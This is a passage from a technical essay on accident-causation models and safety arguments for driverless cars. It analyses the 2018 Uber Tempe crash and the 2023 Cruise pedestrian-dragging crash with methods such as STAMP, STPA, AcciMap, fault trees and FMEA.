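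A rough calculation from NTSB's figures shows how much the earlier seconds mattered. Uber limited the software's braking to a = 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could build up to j = 5 metres per second cubed. Full braking therefore took T = a/j = 1.4 seconds to arrive. From a speed v, the distance needed to stop was

d = vT − jT³/6 + (v − jT²/2)²/(2a)

At 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), this comes to 28 − 2.3 + 16.3, or 42 metres. The car was that far from Herzberg about 2.2 seconds before impact. Until then, software that had predicted her path could have stopped the car short of her within its ordinary limits. Because Uber's software had discarded her earlier positions, it recognised the emergency only when about 22 metres remained, too late to stop. Removing the one-second delay and braking at once under the same limits would have reduced the speed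 of impact only from 39 miles an hour to about 35. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash as well, the speed would have been about 23.

### Chains of events

The oldest family of accident models treats an accident as the end of a chain of causes. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, described five steps, each causing the next, and compared them to a row of dominoes. A person's ancestry and social surroundings lead to a personal fault, which leads to an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, then to the accident, and finally to the injury. Heinrich thought the best step to remove was the unsafe act or mechanical hazard.

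At Tempe the chain would start with the operator's phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. NTSB's statement of probable cause follows this chain, naming her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The evidence for it is strong. In a test at the site, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. But a chain has no natural beginning, so an analyst can stop at the phone or ask why Uber had left one person alone to monitor the car. Heinrich's theory gives the analyst little reason to look beyond the phone.

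Fault trees, which date from work at Bell Laboratories around 1962, can combine several chains of events. The analyst writes the accident at the top and works down through the events that could produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and an OR gate joins events when any one is enough. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019), a comparison of methods, includes a tree for Tempe with three main branches under an AND gate: Herzberg crossed where she did, the automatic emergency braking did not work, and the operator reacted too late. Preventing any one of the three would have prevented the collision. The tree traces the operator's late reaction to long shifts of repetitive work alone in the car, so a fault tree can include working conditions.

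The software is harder to fit into the fault tree. It reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so an analyst who lists only broken parts at the bottom of her tree has nothing to enter for it. She could enter "software discards earlier positions", but only if she already knew that it did.

### Layers of defence

The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up, so a cause in this model is a gap in a defence. Some holes are active failures, meaning errors and violations by people at the controls. Others are latent conditions, which designers or managers created earlier and which may do no harm for years.

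The Volvo had left the factory with a system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not react. Uber disabled this system whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The true benefit may have been smaller, because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, and the system covered pedestrians only up to 43 miles an hour, about the car's speed when the brakes would have come on. Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems before testing resumed nine months after the crash.

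Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. Before then, one operator watched the road and the other recorded unusual events. A new tablet simplified the recording, and having one operator do both jobs let Uber run more cars. Managers could review video of the operators but rarely did unless somebody had reported a violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found that 18 operators had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others.

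An analyst looking for weakened defences would find all of this, but could more easily miss how the defences weakened one another. Uber let its software hold back the brakes because an operator was there to deal with emergencies. The NTSB regards the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so she was probably relying on the software. Separate slices do not show this dependence, which makes the two defences much weaker than they seem.

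### Systemic models

Other theorists look for causes in how the whole system works. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in some technologies because their parts interact in many hidden ways and are "tightly coupled", meaning that one event follows another with little slack for anyone to step in. Small failures, he argued, will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw, and extra safety devices can add more interactions. Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for unforeseen interactions, so Tempe fits his theory only in part. The delay in braking is a fair example, since an unstable classifier left little time to react and a precaution against needless braking used up most of it. The operator's phone use is not, because Uber already knew that operators used their phones.

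Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described in 1997 how organisations drift towards danger. People at every level try to save money and effort, and many small, sensible savings can bring the work close to the limit of safety without anyone intending it. His AcciMap is a diagram with levels running from government down to equipment, with arrows connecting the decisions and events at each level. A map of the Tempe crash would show at the top that Arizona let companies test automated cars without applying for approval. Lower down, it would show that Uber had no safety department or formal safety plan and had cut the crew in each car to one person. An AcciMap shows these decisions together well, but a box marked "pedestrian misclassified" would not show an engineer what to change in the software.

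The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, starts with ordinary work. It breaks an activity into functions and describes each by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and control. People and machines never perform a function in exactly the same way twice. Usually the variation does no harm, but several variations can reinforce one another and cause an accident. The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 23 minutes before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. Her last glance before the collision lasted about five seconds. The longer glance shows how normal the behaviour had become, but an analyst who studied only failures would have no reason to notice it. FRAM is less suited to analysing the software, because the software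 discarded its data in the same way every time.

Nancy Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), published in 2004, treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while its behaviour stays within limits called safety constraints, for example that the car must not drive into a person. Controllers, which can be software, people, companies or regulators, enforce these constraints. Each controller gives commands to the level below and receives feedback from it. Each also has a "process model", which is its picture of whatever it controls. Accidents happen when controllers fail to enforce a constraint, which can happen even if no part is broken. A command may be missing, wrong or late, feedback may not arrive, or a process model may not match reality.

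At Tempe the mismatch ran through several levels:

- **Software:** Its process model contained a stationary object or a vehicle in the next lane, when in reality a person was walking into the car's path. It threw away the feedback that could have corrected this.
- **Operator:** She seems to have believed that the car could look after itself, and it gave her no signal when it began to hold back the brakes.
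- **Uber:** It had a rule against phones but seldom checked the videos that would have shown whether operators obeyed it.
- **Arizona:** It required a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside, so it received none about this one.

STAMP does well on this crash because asking whether a controller's beliefs matched the facts leads to both the discarded positions and the unwatched videos. But Stanton and colleagues point out that drawing the control structure takes time and expertise, that environmental and complicated human factors are hard to include in it, and that real organisations may not form a neat hierarchy. Herzberg is also hard to place in it, since the only controls on her were traffic law and some signs. STAMP also gives no probabilities, so an analyst needs something else to decide which failure of control matters most.

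The models lead investigators to different evidence and different remedies:

| Model | Evidence to collect | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | The sequence of acts, from witnesses, video and phone records | Remove the unsafe act or hazard by training, discipline or guards |
| Fault tree | Combinations of events that would be enough for the accident | Prevent an event that the combination needs |
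| Swiss cheese | The defences in place and the history of their weaknesses | Repair defences or add more |
| Normal accidents | Hidden interactions and the time available to intervene | Simplify, add slack, or give up the technology |
| AcciMap | Decisions, budgets and rules at every level | Change several levels together |
| FRAM | How the work goes on days without accidents | Monitor variation and limit it |
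| STAMP | Each controller's commands, feedback and beliefs | Add or strengthen constraints and feedback |

### Eight methods on one crash

Stanton and colleagues wanted to choose a method for a proposed British body that would investigate road collisions. They selected eight, guided by citation counts, recent research and specialists' advice, and applied each to the Tempe crash. They used fault trees, AcciMap, FRAM and CAST, the version of STAMP for analysing past accidents. They also used HFACS, which sorts human and organisational failures into categories based on Reason's model. The other three were bow-tie diagrams, which put the causes of a hazardous event on one side and its consequences on the other; STEP, which plots on a timeline what each person or machine did; and EAST, which maps the networks of tasks, people and information and marks the points that performed badly.

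They then rated the methods on four sets of criteria. Only AcciMap and CAST covered all six levels of the system, from equipment to government, while the bow-tie covered three. AcciMap satisfied six of seven principles of accident causation taken from Rasmussen, compared with five for most of the others and three for FRAM. It tied with fault trees for first place on methodological criteria, such as reliability and validity, and came first on practical ones, such as ease of use. Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap. Their analysis identified 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events, and led to 21 possible recommendations, ranging from international standards for road testing to locking phones in the glovebox. A companion paper by Stanton and Salmon, *Actor Map and AcciMap*, presents this as a way of moving attention from the driver and pedestrian to the wider system.

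This ranking deserves some caution. Two of the four sets of criteria come from Rasmussen, whose theory AcciMap puts into practice. Stanton and colleagues concede that AcciMap's high score on his principles is perhaps no surprise. The ratings also rest on the researchers' own expert judgement, according to *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), the version published by the RAC Foundation, the motoring charity that sponsored the work. Stanton helped to create EAST and did not recommend it, so there is no sign that the researchers simply favoured their own work. But for most of the methods, they found little evidence on whether different analysts would reach the same result.

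They also worked from a short preliminary report and news stories, before NTSB had finished its investigation. All eight analyses cite the disabled Volvo braking, and several say Uber's system tried to trigger it without success. NTSB ultimately found that Uber's software could apply the brakes itself but was designed to hold them back. None of the eight written analyses mentions the one-second delay or the discarded positions. Stanton and colleagues describe the road as unlit, but NTSB found that the streetlights were bright enough for the operator to have seen Herzberg.

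### Who was responsible

Explaining how the crash happened does not settle who should answer for it. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, University of York, 2024) distinguishes four senses of responsibility. Role responsibility means having a task or duty. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. Legal responsibility means being liable to punishment or compensation, and moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. Each statement in the paper's model has the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission.

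They model the Tempe crash in two diagrams. The first shows the tasks before the accident: the software warns of collisions, the operator watches the road and steps in, and Uber monitors her and analyses the risks. The second uses guidewords such as "missing", "late" and "insufficient" to mark what went wrong with each task. For example, the software's warning was late and Uber's risk analysis was insufficient. The software helped to cause the crash but cannot be guilty of anything, since it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person.

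The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim out of court. Ryan and colleagues list seven causal contributions to the crash. Four concern Uber, and no court tested its liability for any of them. Ryan and colleagues also worry about operators becoming a "liability sink", people who take the blame for machine behaviour they did not create. The term explains why blame can fall on the person nearest the machine, but it fits Tempe only partly, because the operator had broken a clear rule.

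This method assigns responsibility for causes that others have found. Ryan and colleagues relied mainly on the NTSB's findings and another researcher's study of the organisation, and they acknowledge that they already knew how the accident happened. The method could be more useful before an accident, when a company can still change who does what. For example, if Uber had applied the guideword "overloaded" to the operator's tasks in 2017, it might have reconsidered putting only one person in the car.

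### Using more than one model

Critics of accident models object that analysts find only what their model prepares them to find. A more serious problem with the broader theories is that hardly any crash could prove Reason or Leveson wrong, because after any accident, some defence must have had a hole in it and some control must have been inadequate. STAMP's fit with the Tempe crash is therefore weak evidence that STAMP is true. A better test is whether it leads people to useful facts they would otherwise have missed.

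The usual reply is to use several models together. Stanton and colleagues encourage investigators to explore methods other than the one they always use. For the Tempe crash, an AcciMap would include Arizona's role and Uber's staffing, FRAM would include the long glances that did no harm, and STAMP would direct an analyst to the software. Using several models takes more work and produces a longer list of causes, with no agreed way to rank them.

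Adding models also can't correct a mistake in the evidence they share. Stanton and colleagues applied eight methods to the same incomplete facts. A second model helps most when it leads investigators to collect new facts. For instance, they might ask the police for phone records and also ask Uber's engineers how the software handled a change in an object's classification.

Some of the important facts were available before the crash. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB they met jaywalkers routinely. But the software's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Anyone at Uber who had compared the training course with the software's assumptions in 2017 could have found the hazard.

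## How an accident model supplies the claims of a safety argument

Investigators can use an accident model after a crash to decide which facts to collect, and engineers can use the same model beforehand to work out what their safety argument has to claim. The engineers apply a hazard analysis based on the model, which gives them a list of causes. For each cause, they write a safety requirement that would block it, claim that the system meets the requirement, and collect evidence for that claim. In the taxi company's argument, the hazards and causes belong to premise 2, and the requirements and their evidence belong to premise 3.

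A driverless taxi that has just hit something can stay where it is or pull over to the kerb. If it stays, it may block an ambulance, or another vehicle may run into it. If it pulls over, it may injure somebody trapped underneath. Telling the software to seek a minimal risk condition does not determine which it should choose, because both choices end in a stop.

### The four steps of STPA

STPA applies Leveson's theory that accidents result from inadequate control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps.

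The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which here might be a death or injury, or a delay to an emergency vehicle. They then list the hazards, each of which should be something the company can control. The company can control whether its taxi moves, and after a collision, movement is most dangerous to somebody under the wheels. Hazard H1 is therefore that the taxi moves while a person is beneath it. "A person is lying in the road" would not qualify as a hazard, because the company cannot keep people out of the road. Hazard H2 is that the taxi is stationary where it blocks an emergency vehicle or where traffic can run into it.

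In the second step the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls the taxi, with which commands, and on what information. A simple version would have four levels:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Hold still, pull over, drive on | Cameras, lidar, collision sensors, wheel speeds | Where everybody near the taxi is |
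| Remote staff | Keep the taxi still, release it | Video and sound from the taxi, calls from the scene | Whether anybody is hurt or trapped |
| Company managers | Run the fleet, ground it | Reports from remote staff, data from the taxi | Whether other taxis could do the same |
| Regulator | Grant, restrict or suspend the permit | The company's reports | Whether the company has the hazard under control |

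The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. The analysts take each command and ask how it could create a hazard if the controller gave it, withheld it, mistimed it or applied it for the wrong duration. "Pull over" can go wrong in all four ways:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The software pulls over while a person is beneath the taxi | H1 |
| Withheld | The software does not pull over when nobody is near the taxi and it is blocking a fire engine | H2 |
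| Mistimed | The software pulls over before anybody has checked where the injured person is | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The software keeps pulling over after the wheels meet unexplained resistance | H1 |

Because of the second row, engineers cannot simply forbid the taxi to move after a collision.

In the fourth step the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about. (They also look for cases in which the controller gives the right command and the vehicle does not carry it out.) The software might pull over with a person beneath the taxi for these reasons:

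- **Scenario A:** The person is too close to the bumper for the sensors to see. The software relies on the last position it recorded, which was beside the taxi.
- **Scenario B:** The software tracked the person until the impact and then lost them. It deletes the track and treats the space as empty.
- **Scenario C:** The software has no instruction to wait for help. Remote staff connect and see what has happened, but the taxi is already moving.

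All three can happen with every part of the taxi working as designed. Together with the "wrong duration" row, they lead to four requirements:

- **R1:** After a collision with anything that may be a person, the taxi holds still until the software has confirmed that nobody is beneath it. A failure to detect anybody does not count as confirmation.
- **R2:** If the software loses track of a person close to the taxi, it assumes that the person is still there.
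- **R3:** If the software cannot confirm that the space is clear, only a remote operator with a live view can release the taxi.
- **R4:** If the wheels meet unexplained resistance after a collision, the taxi stops at once.

These requirements make H2 more likely because they keep the taxi in the road longer. The company would have to limit that risk separately, for example with hazard lights and a maximum time for remote staff to answer.

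The safety argument now gains a new branch. In GSN it might run like this:

- **Goal G3:** After a collision, the taxi does not move while a person is beneath it.
- **Strategy S2:** Argue over every unsafe control action that the analysis linked to H1.
- **Goal G4:** R1 to R4 prevent these actions in every loss scenario that the analysts found.
- **Solution Sn2:** An independent review that traces each scenario to a requirement.
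- **Goal G5:** The taxi as built meets R1 to R4.
- **Solution Sn3:** Track tests with dummies under and beside the taxi, and timed drills with remote staff.

G4 and G5 together make up premise 3. The tests for G5 would not show that R1 is the wrong rule for a burning taxi.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, one of them responded incorrectly after a collision. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's dealings with its regulators, and Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Both reports are in Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges their timelines and draws the engineering lessons that both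 reports left out of scope.

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction. A woman stepped onto the far crosswalk against the pedestrian signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour, threw her into the Cruise car's path and later left the scene. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at 18.6 miles an hour, and its left front wheel ran over her.

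Just before this impact, the car's lidar could detect little more than her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The collision software relied on this incomplete track and classified a frontal impact as a side impact. A frontal classification would have triggered an emergency stop. The side classification triggered a milder response, in which the car looks for a place to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not accept the position because of an error in the car's map. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her and started moving again a twentieth of a second later.

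The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet in search of a stopping place. This one stopped sooner because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software registered the mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed. Koopman therefore classes the problem as functional insufficiencies, which are limits of specification or performance that can cause harm even when every part works as designed.

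R1 would have kept the car still. The software had detected a collision, and Cruise's design already treated anything the car hit that was not a vehicle or other large object as a possible person. The rule would have applied whichever side the impact was on and whatever the map showed. R3 would have given the remote staff time to look. They connected within five seconds, about three seconds too late to stop the car from moving off. R4 might have shortened the dragging. The car's traction control reacted to her resistance 3.8 seconds after the impact, but the car took another five seconds to stop. R2 is harder to judge, because the software was still tracking her, but in the wrong place.

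None of the four requirements addresses the first impact, on which the two analyses differ. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by starting to brake by then. Koopman concludes that it had enough time, but that is true only if the software needed no time to recognise her. His other criticisms are stronger. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. It also did not react when the Nissan hit her in full view of its cameras, two seconds before it would have had to start braking. An analysis of the command "pull over" would have missed both problems, so the analysts would have had to examine "accelerate" and "brake" as well.

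Anyone who derives R1 today knows how this crash ended. Scenario A resembles Exponent's findings too closely to be evidence that STPA would have led Cruise's engineers to them in 2022. In a full analysis, the relevant row would have been one of hundreds, and a tired analyst might have missed it. But the engineers did not need to foresee the Nissan's part in the crash. Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and the sequence was certainly unusual, but to ask when pulling over would be dangerous, an engineer needs to know only that people sometimes end up under cars.

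Koopman suspects that the car was designed to get out of the way partly because San Francisco officials had complained that stalled driverless cars were blocking streets, sometimes for hours. R1 would probably not have made that problem much worse, since Cruise had driven more than five million miles before this first injury to a pedestrian. But R1 would also apply to harmless bumps against objects that the software could not identify, which may be more common. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), manufacturers in the state must now describe how their vehicles reach a minimal risk condition. They must also report when a vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve or drive it, which gives regulators some information about both hazards.

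### What the people above the software knew

The remote staff were contractors in Arizona. According to notes that a Cruise employee took about a week later, one of them had seen the woman "flung onto hood", and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. Cruise first graded the crash as minor, apparently based on the remote centre's description. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had done so.

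At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer studied data from the remote centre and told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators that day. Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions, but in several meetings a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. Engineers asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

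Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone intended to mislead them. The lawyers based that finding on Cruise's documents and interviews with its staff and contractors, and did not interview the regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a human operator.

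An STPA limited to the driving software would leave all this out. In the four-level control structure, the regulator lacked the feedback it needed to decide about the permit, and the managers withheld the command to ground the fleet while the hazard remained. These problems also lead to requirements. For example, remote staff could be required to call an ambulance and report any possible injury at once, as Koopman recommends, and the company could be required to state the known facts to its regulator in words. Drills and audits of the safety management system would provide evidence that such requirements are met.

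### The same hazard in a fault tree and a failure-modes table

A fault tree for H1 has "the taxi moves while a person is beneath it" at the top. Below that, an AND gate joins "a person is beneath the taxi" and "the taxi moves". The taxi can move because the brakes do not hold or because the software commands it to, so an OR gate joins these two causes. The software commands the taxi to move if it calculates that the taxi should pull over and fails to detect the person underneath.

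The analyst reads the minimal cut sets from this tree, which are the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the top event. One is "person beneath, brakes do not hold", and another is "person beneath, pull-over due, person not recognised". As with the discarded positions at Tempe, an analyst would include the second only if she already suspected that working software could overlook a person.

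A fault tree, however, can produce a number, which STPA cannot. Suppose that one in ten collisions with pedestrians leaves somebody under the taxi, that the software overlooks one struck pedestrian in 20, and that it always tries to pull over. If the first two rates are independent, multiplying them gives one dragging in every 200 such collisions. But the car's sensors are worst at detecting people underneath it. If the software overlooks half of them, the result is one in 20. In the Cruise crash, for example, the woman's position in front of the bumper hid most of her from the lidar.

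Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the parts of the system, asks how each could fail, and follows the effect upwards. She then rates severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. With invented ratings, three rows for the taxi might be:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect after a collision | Severity × frequency × detection |
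|---|---|---|---|
| Brake actuator | Does not hold | The taxi rolls over the person | 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 |
| Lidar | Gives no data | The software cannot locate the person | 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 |
| Wheel-speed sensor | Gives a constant reading | The software misses the resistance at the wheel | 10 × 2 × 6 = 120 |

The FMEA table makes the analyst consider every part, so she is less likely to forget a wheel-speed sensor than someone who begins with commands. The table would not normally include a lidar that works perfectly but detects only a leg. She could add a row for "collision software reports the wrong side" if she counts software functions as parts and thinks of that error. The remote staff's late connection would hardly fit in the table. A misaligned camera is a typical FMEA entry. Technicians had recalibrated the car's right front camera on the morning of the Cruise crash, but as far as Exponent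 could tell, the camera's alignment had nothing to do with the crash.

*A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) similarly argues that the usual safety assessment for aircraft is of limited use for modern designs, in which harmful interactions and flawed requirements have become harder to recognise. Leveson created STPA, so she is not a neutral judge of its rivals. The pull-over example supports the more modest conclusion that a company should use FMEA for the parts, STPA for the decisions, and a fault tree where it has rates reliable enough to multiply.

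### Patterns for arguing from an analysis

Many safety arguments cite a whole hazard analysis as a single piece of evidence, so a reader cannot see which finding supports which claim. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) offers a three-module GSN pattern that shows these links. The main module divides the top claim between single failures, covered by FMEA, and dangerous system-level events, covered by fault trees and STPA. The second module follows the reasoning of the chosen method. For a fault tree, the claim is that the designers have eliminated each critical cut set or made it rare enough. For FMEA, the module addresses the failure modes with high risk priority numbers, and for STPA it goes from an accident to its hazards and the unsafe control actions behind them. The third module contains the claims that, for each countermeasure, the right requirements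 have been identified and built into the design, and the result has been verified.

Their example is a train door. One dangerous event is the train departing with its doors open, and one cut set for this event is a broken optical encoder (a position sensor) combined with faulty additional infrared sensors. The countermeasure is more robust sensors, and the claims beneath it cover the sensors' requirements, implementation and verification. In the taxi fragment, G4 and its review would belong to the second module, and G5 and its tests to the third.

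The STPA part of the pattern is less developed than the others. Gleirscher and Carlan apply only fault trees and FMEA to the door. They also suggest reading the STPA goal as a reduction in the probability of accidents, but a company would need other evidence to support that claim. They tried an early version of the pattern with 18 master's students, and four of the six groups could use it directly. This result shows that trained students can follow the pattern, but the trial did not compare their arguments with ones written without it.

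Gleirscher and Carlan expect the pattern to reduce confirmation bias, because the analysts first try to show that hazards exist and only then argue that the system is safe. This is plausible if the analysts are free to report bad news. The pattern would help less in a company where the same team does both jobs under pressure to launch.

In 2012, the software researcher Stefan Wagner sketched a way to combine STPA with assurance cases, the broader class that includes safety cases. According to Gleirscher and Carlan, he also proposed modules for arguments about the development process and the system's environment, which their own pattern lacks. These modules would include claims that competent people did the analysis, for example, or that the streets match the analysis's assumptions. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani have since also combined the two methods, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*.

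*System-Theoretic Analysis and Verification of Software Safety* (Wagner, 2016) extends STPA by connecting its results to software tests and model checking. A model checker is a program that searches all the states of a mathematical model for one that breaks a given rule. For the taxi, the rule could be that the software never commands movement while its record of the person's position is "unknown". A successful check would be very strong evidence that the modelled software obeys this rule, but no evidence that the record changes to "unknown" when a real person disappears under the bumper. In the Cruise crash, the software had the wrong position for the woman. The company would therefore need track tests as well as the model check.

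### From "we applied the method" to "we found all the hazards"

Strategy S2 covers only the unsafe control actions that the analysts found. Gleirscher and Carlan leave to future work the question of whether to trust an analysis. Hawkins and colleagues provide an argument for trusting one. The top goal of their pattern is that the developer has identified "all hazardous scenarios", but in the explanation beneath it, they claim only that the developer has identified them "sufficiently".

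A formal version of STPA can close part of the gap. Thomas proposes one in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* that allows checks for completeness and consistency. Suppose the analysts describe the taxi's situation by whether the space beneath it is clear, occupied or unknown; whether it is in the kerb lane, in another lane or on a level crossing; and whether the remote link is working. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations. With four types of unsafe control action, the analysts have 72 questions to answer about "pull over", and a computer can check that they have answered them all.

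If the analysts had not thought of the space beneath the taxi, there would have been 24 questions, none of them about a person under the taxi, and the computer would still have confirmed that every question was answered. Cruise's collision software sorted impacts into front, rear, left and right. An analyst who borrowed those four categories could have completed her table without considering the space beneath the car.

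Loss scenarios are harder to count, since a controller can be wrong for any number of reasons. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal process for this step, partly to help reviewers find gaps and partly to help beginners who get stuck. Even a perfect process would depend on the control structure from step 2. An analyst who left the remote staff out of that structure would have no reason to write Scenario C. The company's own team has to think of an accident before it happens, so it does not help them that STAMP can describe any accident afterwards as inadequate control.

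The company can defend the weaker claim that competent analysts considered every combination of the losses, controllers, commands and conditions it has listed; that independent reviewers using a different accident model looked for hazards missing from the lists; and that the company has dealt with everything they found. A critic can test each part, and a single overlooked combination would refute the first. The claim doesn't rule out hazards that nobody has found, so the company also needs to watch for them in service.

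Missing a cause is less serious than missing a hazard if the requirements are broad enough. Under R1, a taxi that detects the collision stays still, whether the software lost track of the person because of a blocked lidar, a bad map or something nobody has imagined. A narrower rule, such as "correct the lane edges in the map", would have removed only one of the causes that contributed to the Cruise crash. But R1 depends on H1, so if nobody had identified that hazard, nobody would have written the requirement.

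A company could also estimate how many hazards its analysts miss by giving them the designs of systems that later had accidents, without the outcomes, and counting how many of the hazards they find. If they found all the hazards in a set of 20, the company could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 14% of hazards of that kind. The test would be hard to run fairly because safety engineers tend to know the famous accidents, and the result would be a poor guide to kinds of accident that have not happened yet.

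## How the argument differs from that for conventional safety-critical systems

A hazard analysis is easier to complete for a system that does a narrow job in surroundings its designers largely control. A railway interlocking is one example. It stops a signaller from setting two routes that would bring trains together, and it holds a signal at red until the points ahead have locked. Another is a fly-by-wire flight control, in which computers turn the pilot's movements of the stick into movements of the control surfaces. The safety argument for either system rests largely on six premises:

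1. Engineers can specify the required behaviour in full.
2. Accidents come mainly from failures, meaning that a part breaks or a program departs from its specification.
3. A trained human can take over.
4. The design is stable.
5. The parts have known failure rates.
6. Compliance with an established standard is strong evidence of safety.

An engineer who accepts all six can write the specification, show that the system meets it, calculate how often the parts will fail, add spares until the system's failure rate is low enough, and train people to handle the failures that remain. For airliners, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is about one per billion flight hours.

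None of the premises is entirely true even of interlockings and aircraft, so autonomy may worsen existing problems rather than create new ones. Burton and McDermid (2023) describe a spectrum in *Closing the gaps*. They point out that "fully autonomous" trains and factory machines already exist, but in relatively controlled surroundings, and that better engineering will gradually extend what people can manage safely. They mostly avoid the word "autonomy" because it might suggest a machine that changes its own goals, which they think nobody should use for safety-related work in open surroundings.

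### Specifying the behaviour

In a railway interlocking, a section of track is clear or occupied, points lie one way or the other, and a signal is red or green. A small station with ten track sections, six sets of points and eight signals has at most 2²⁴ combinations of these states, or about 16.8 million, and a computer can check all of them against the safety rules.

The rule "Do not drive into a closed lane" is harder to specify than it looks, because people close lanes with cones, barriers, signs, parked lorries and police cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a Waymo taxi that tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Most human drivers would have understood that the police wanted nobody to pass.

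Burton and McDermid call this problem the semantic gap, meaning the gap between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires. It arises when people's intentions are vaguer and more varied than the written rules. Burton, Habli and colleagues had examined it in *Mind the gaps* (2020), along with two related problems. When a machine causes harm, it may be hard to say who deserves blame and hard for victims to get compensation.

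Burton and McDermid attribute the semantic gap to three causes. The first is that the system's surroundings are complex and unpredictable. The second is that the system itself and its interactions with people and other machines are too. The third is that the system takes over decisions from a human who understood their context. For example, the specification of a railway interlocking need not mention cows on the line because the train driver looks out for them, but the designers of a driverless taxi have to account for cows on the road.

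They also have to think of what people leave unsaid. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision in which a taxi followed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. An officer who signals a car to stop wants it to stay stopped, whether or not its cameras can still detect him. (Waymo's school-bus recall of 2025, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also concerned cars that set off again too soon.)

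Railways have a semantic gap too. Many interlockings detect a train by the electrical connection its wheels make between the rails. Rust or crushed leaves can insulate the wheels and make an occupied section appear clear. Railway engineers learned this from experience and added precautions. This supports the view that the difference is one of degree, but railway engineers can keep a fairly short list of such exceptions, while the list for a city street keeps growing.

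### Accidents in which nothing breaks

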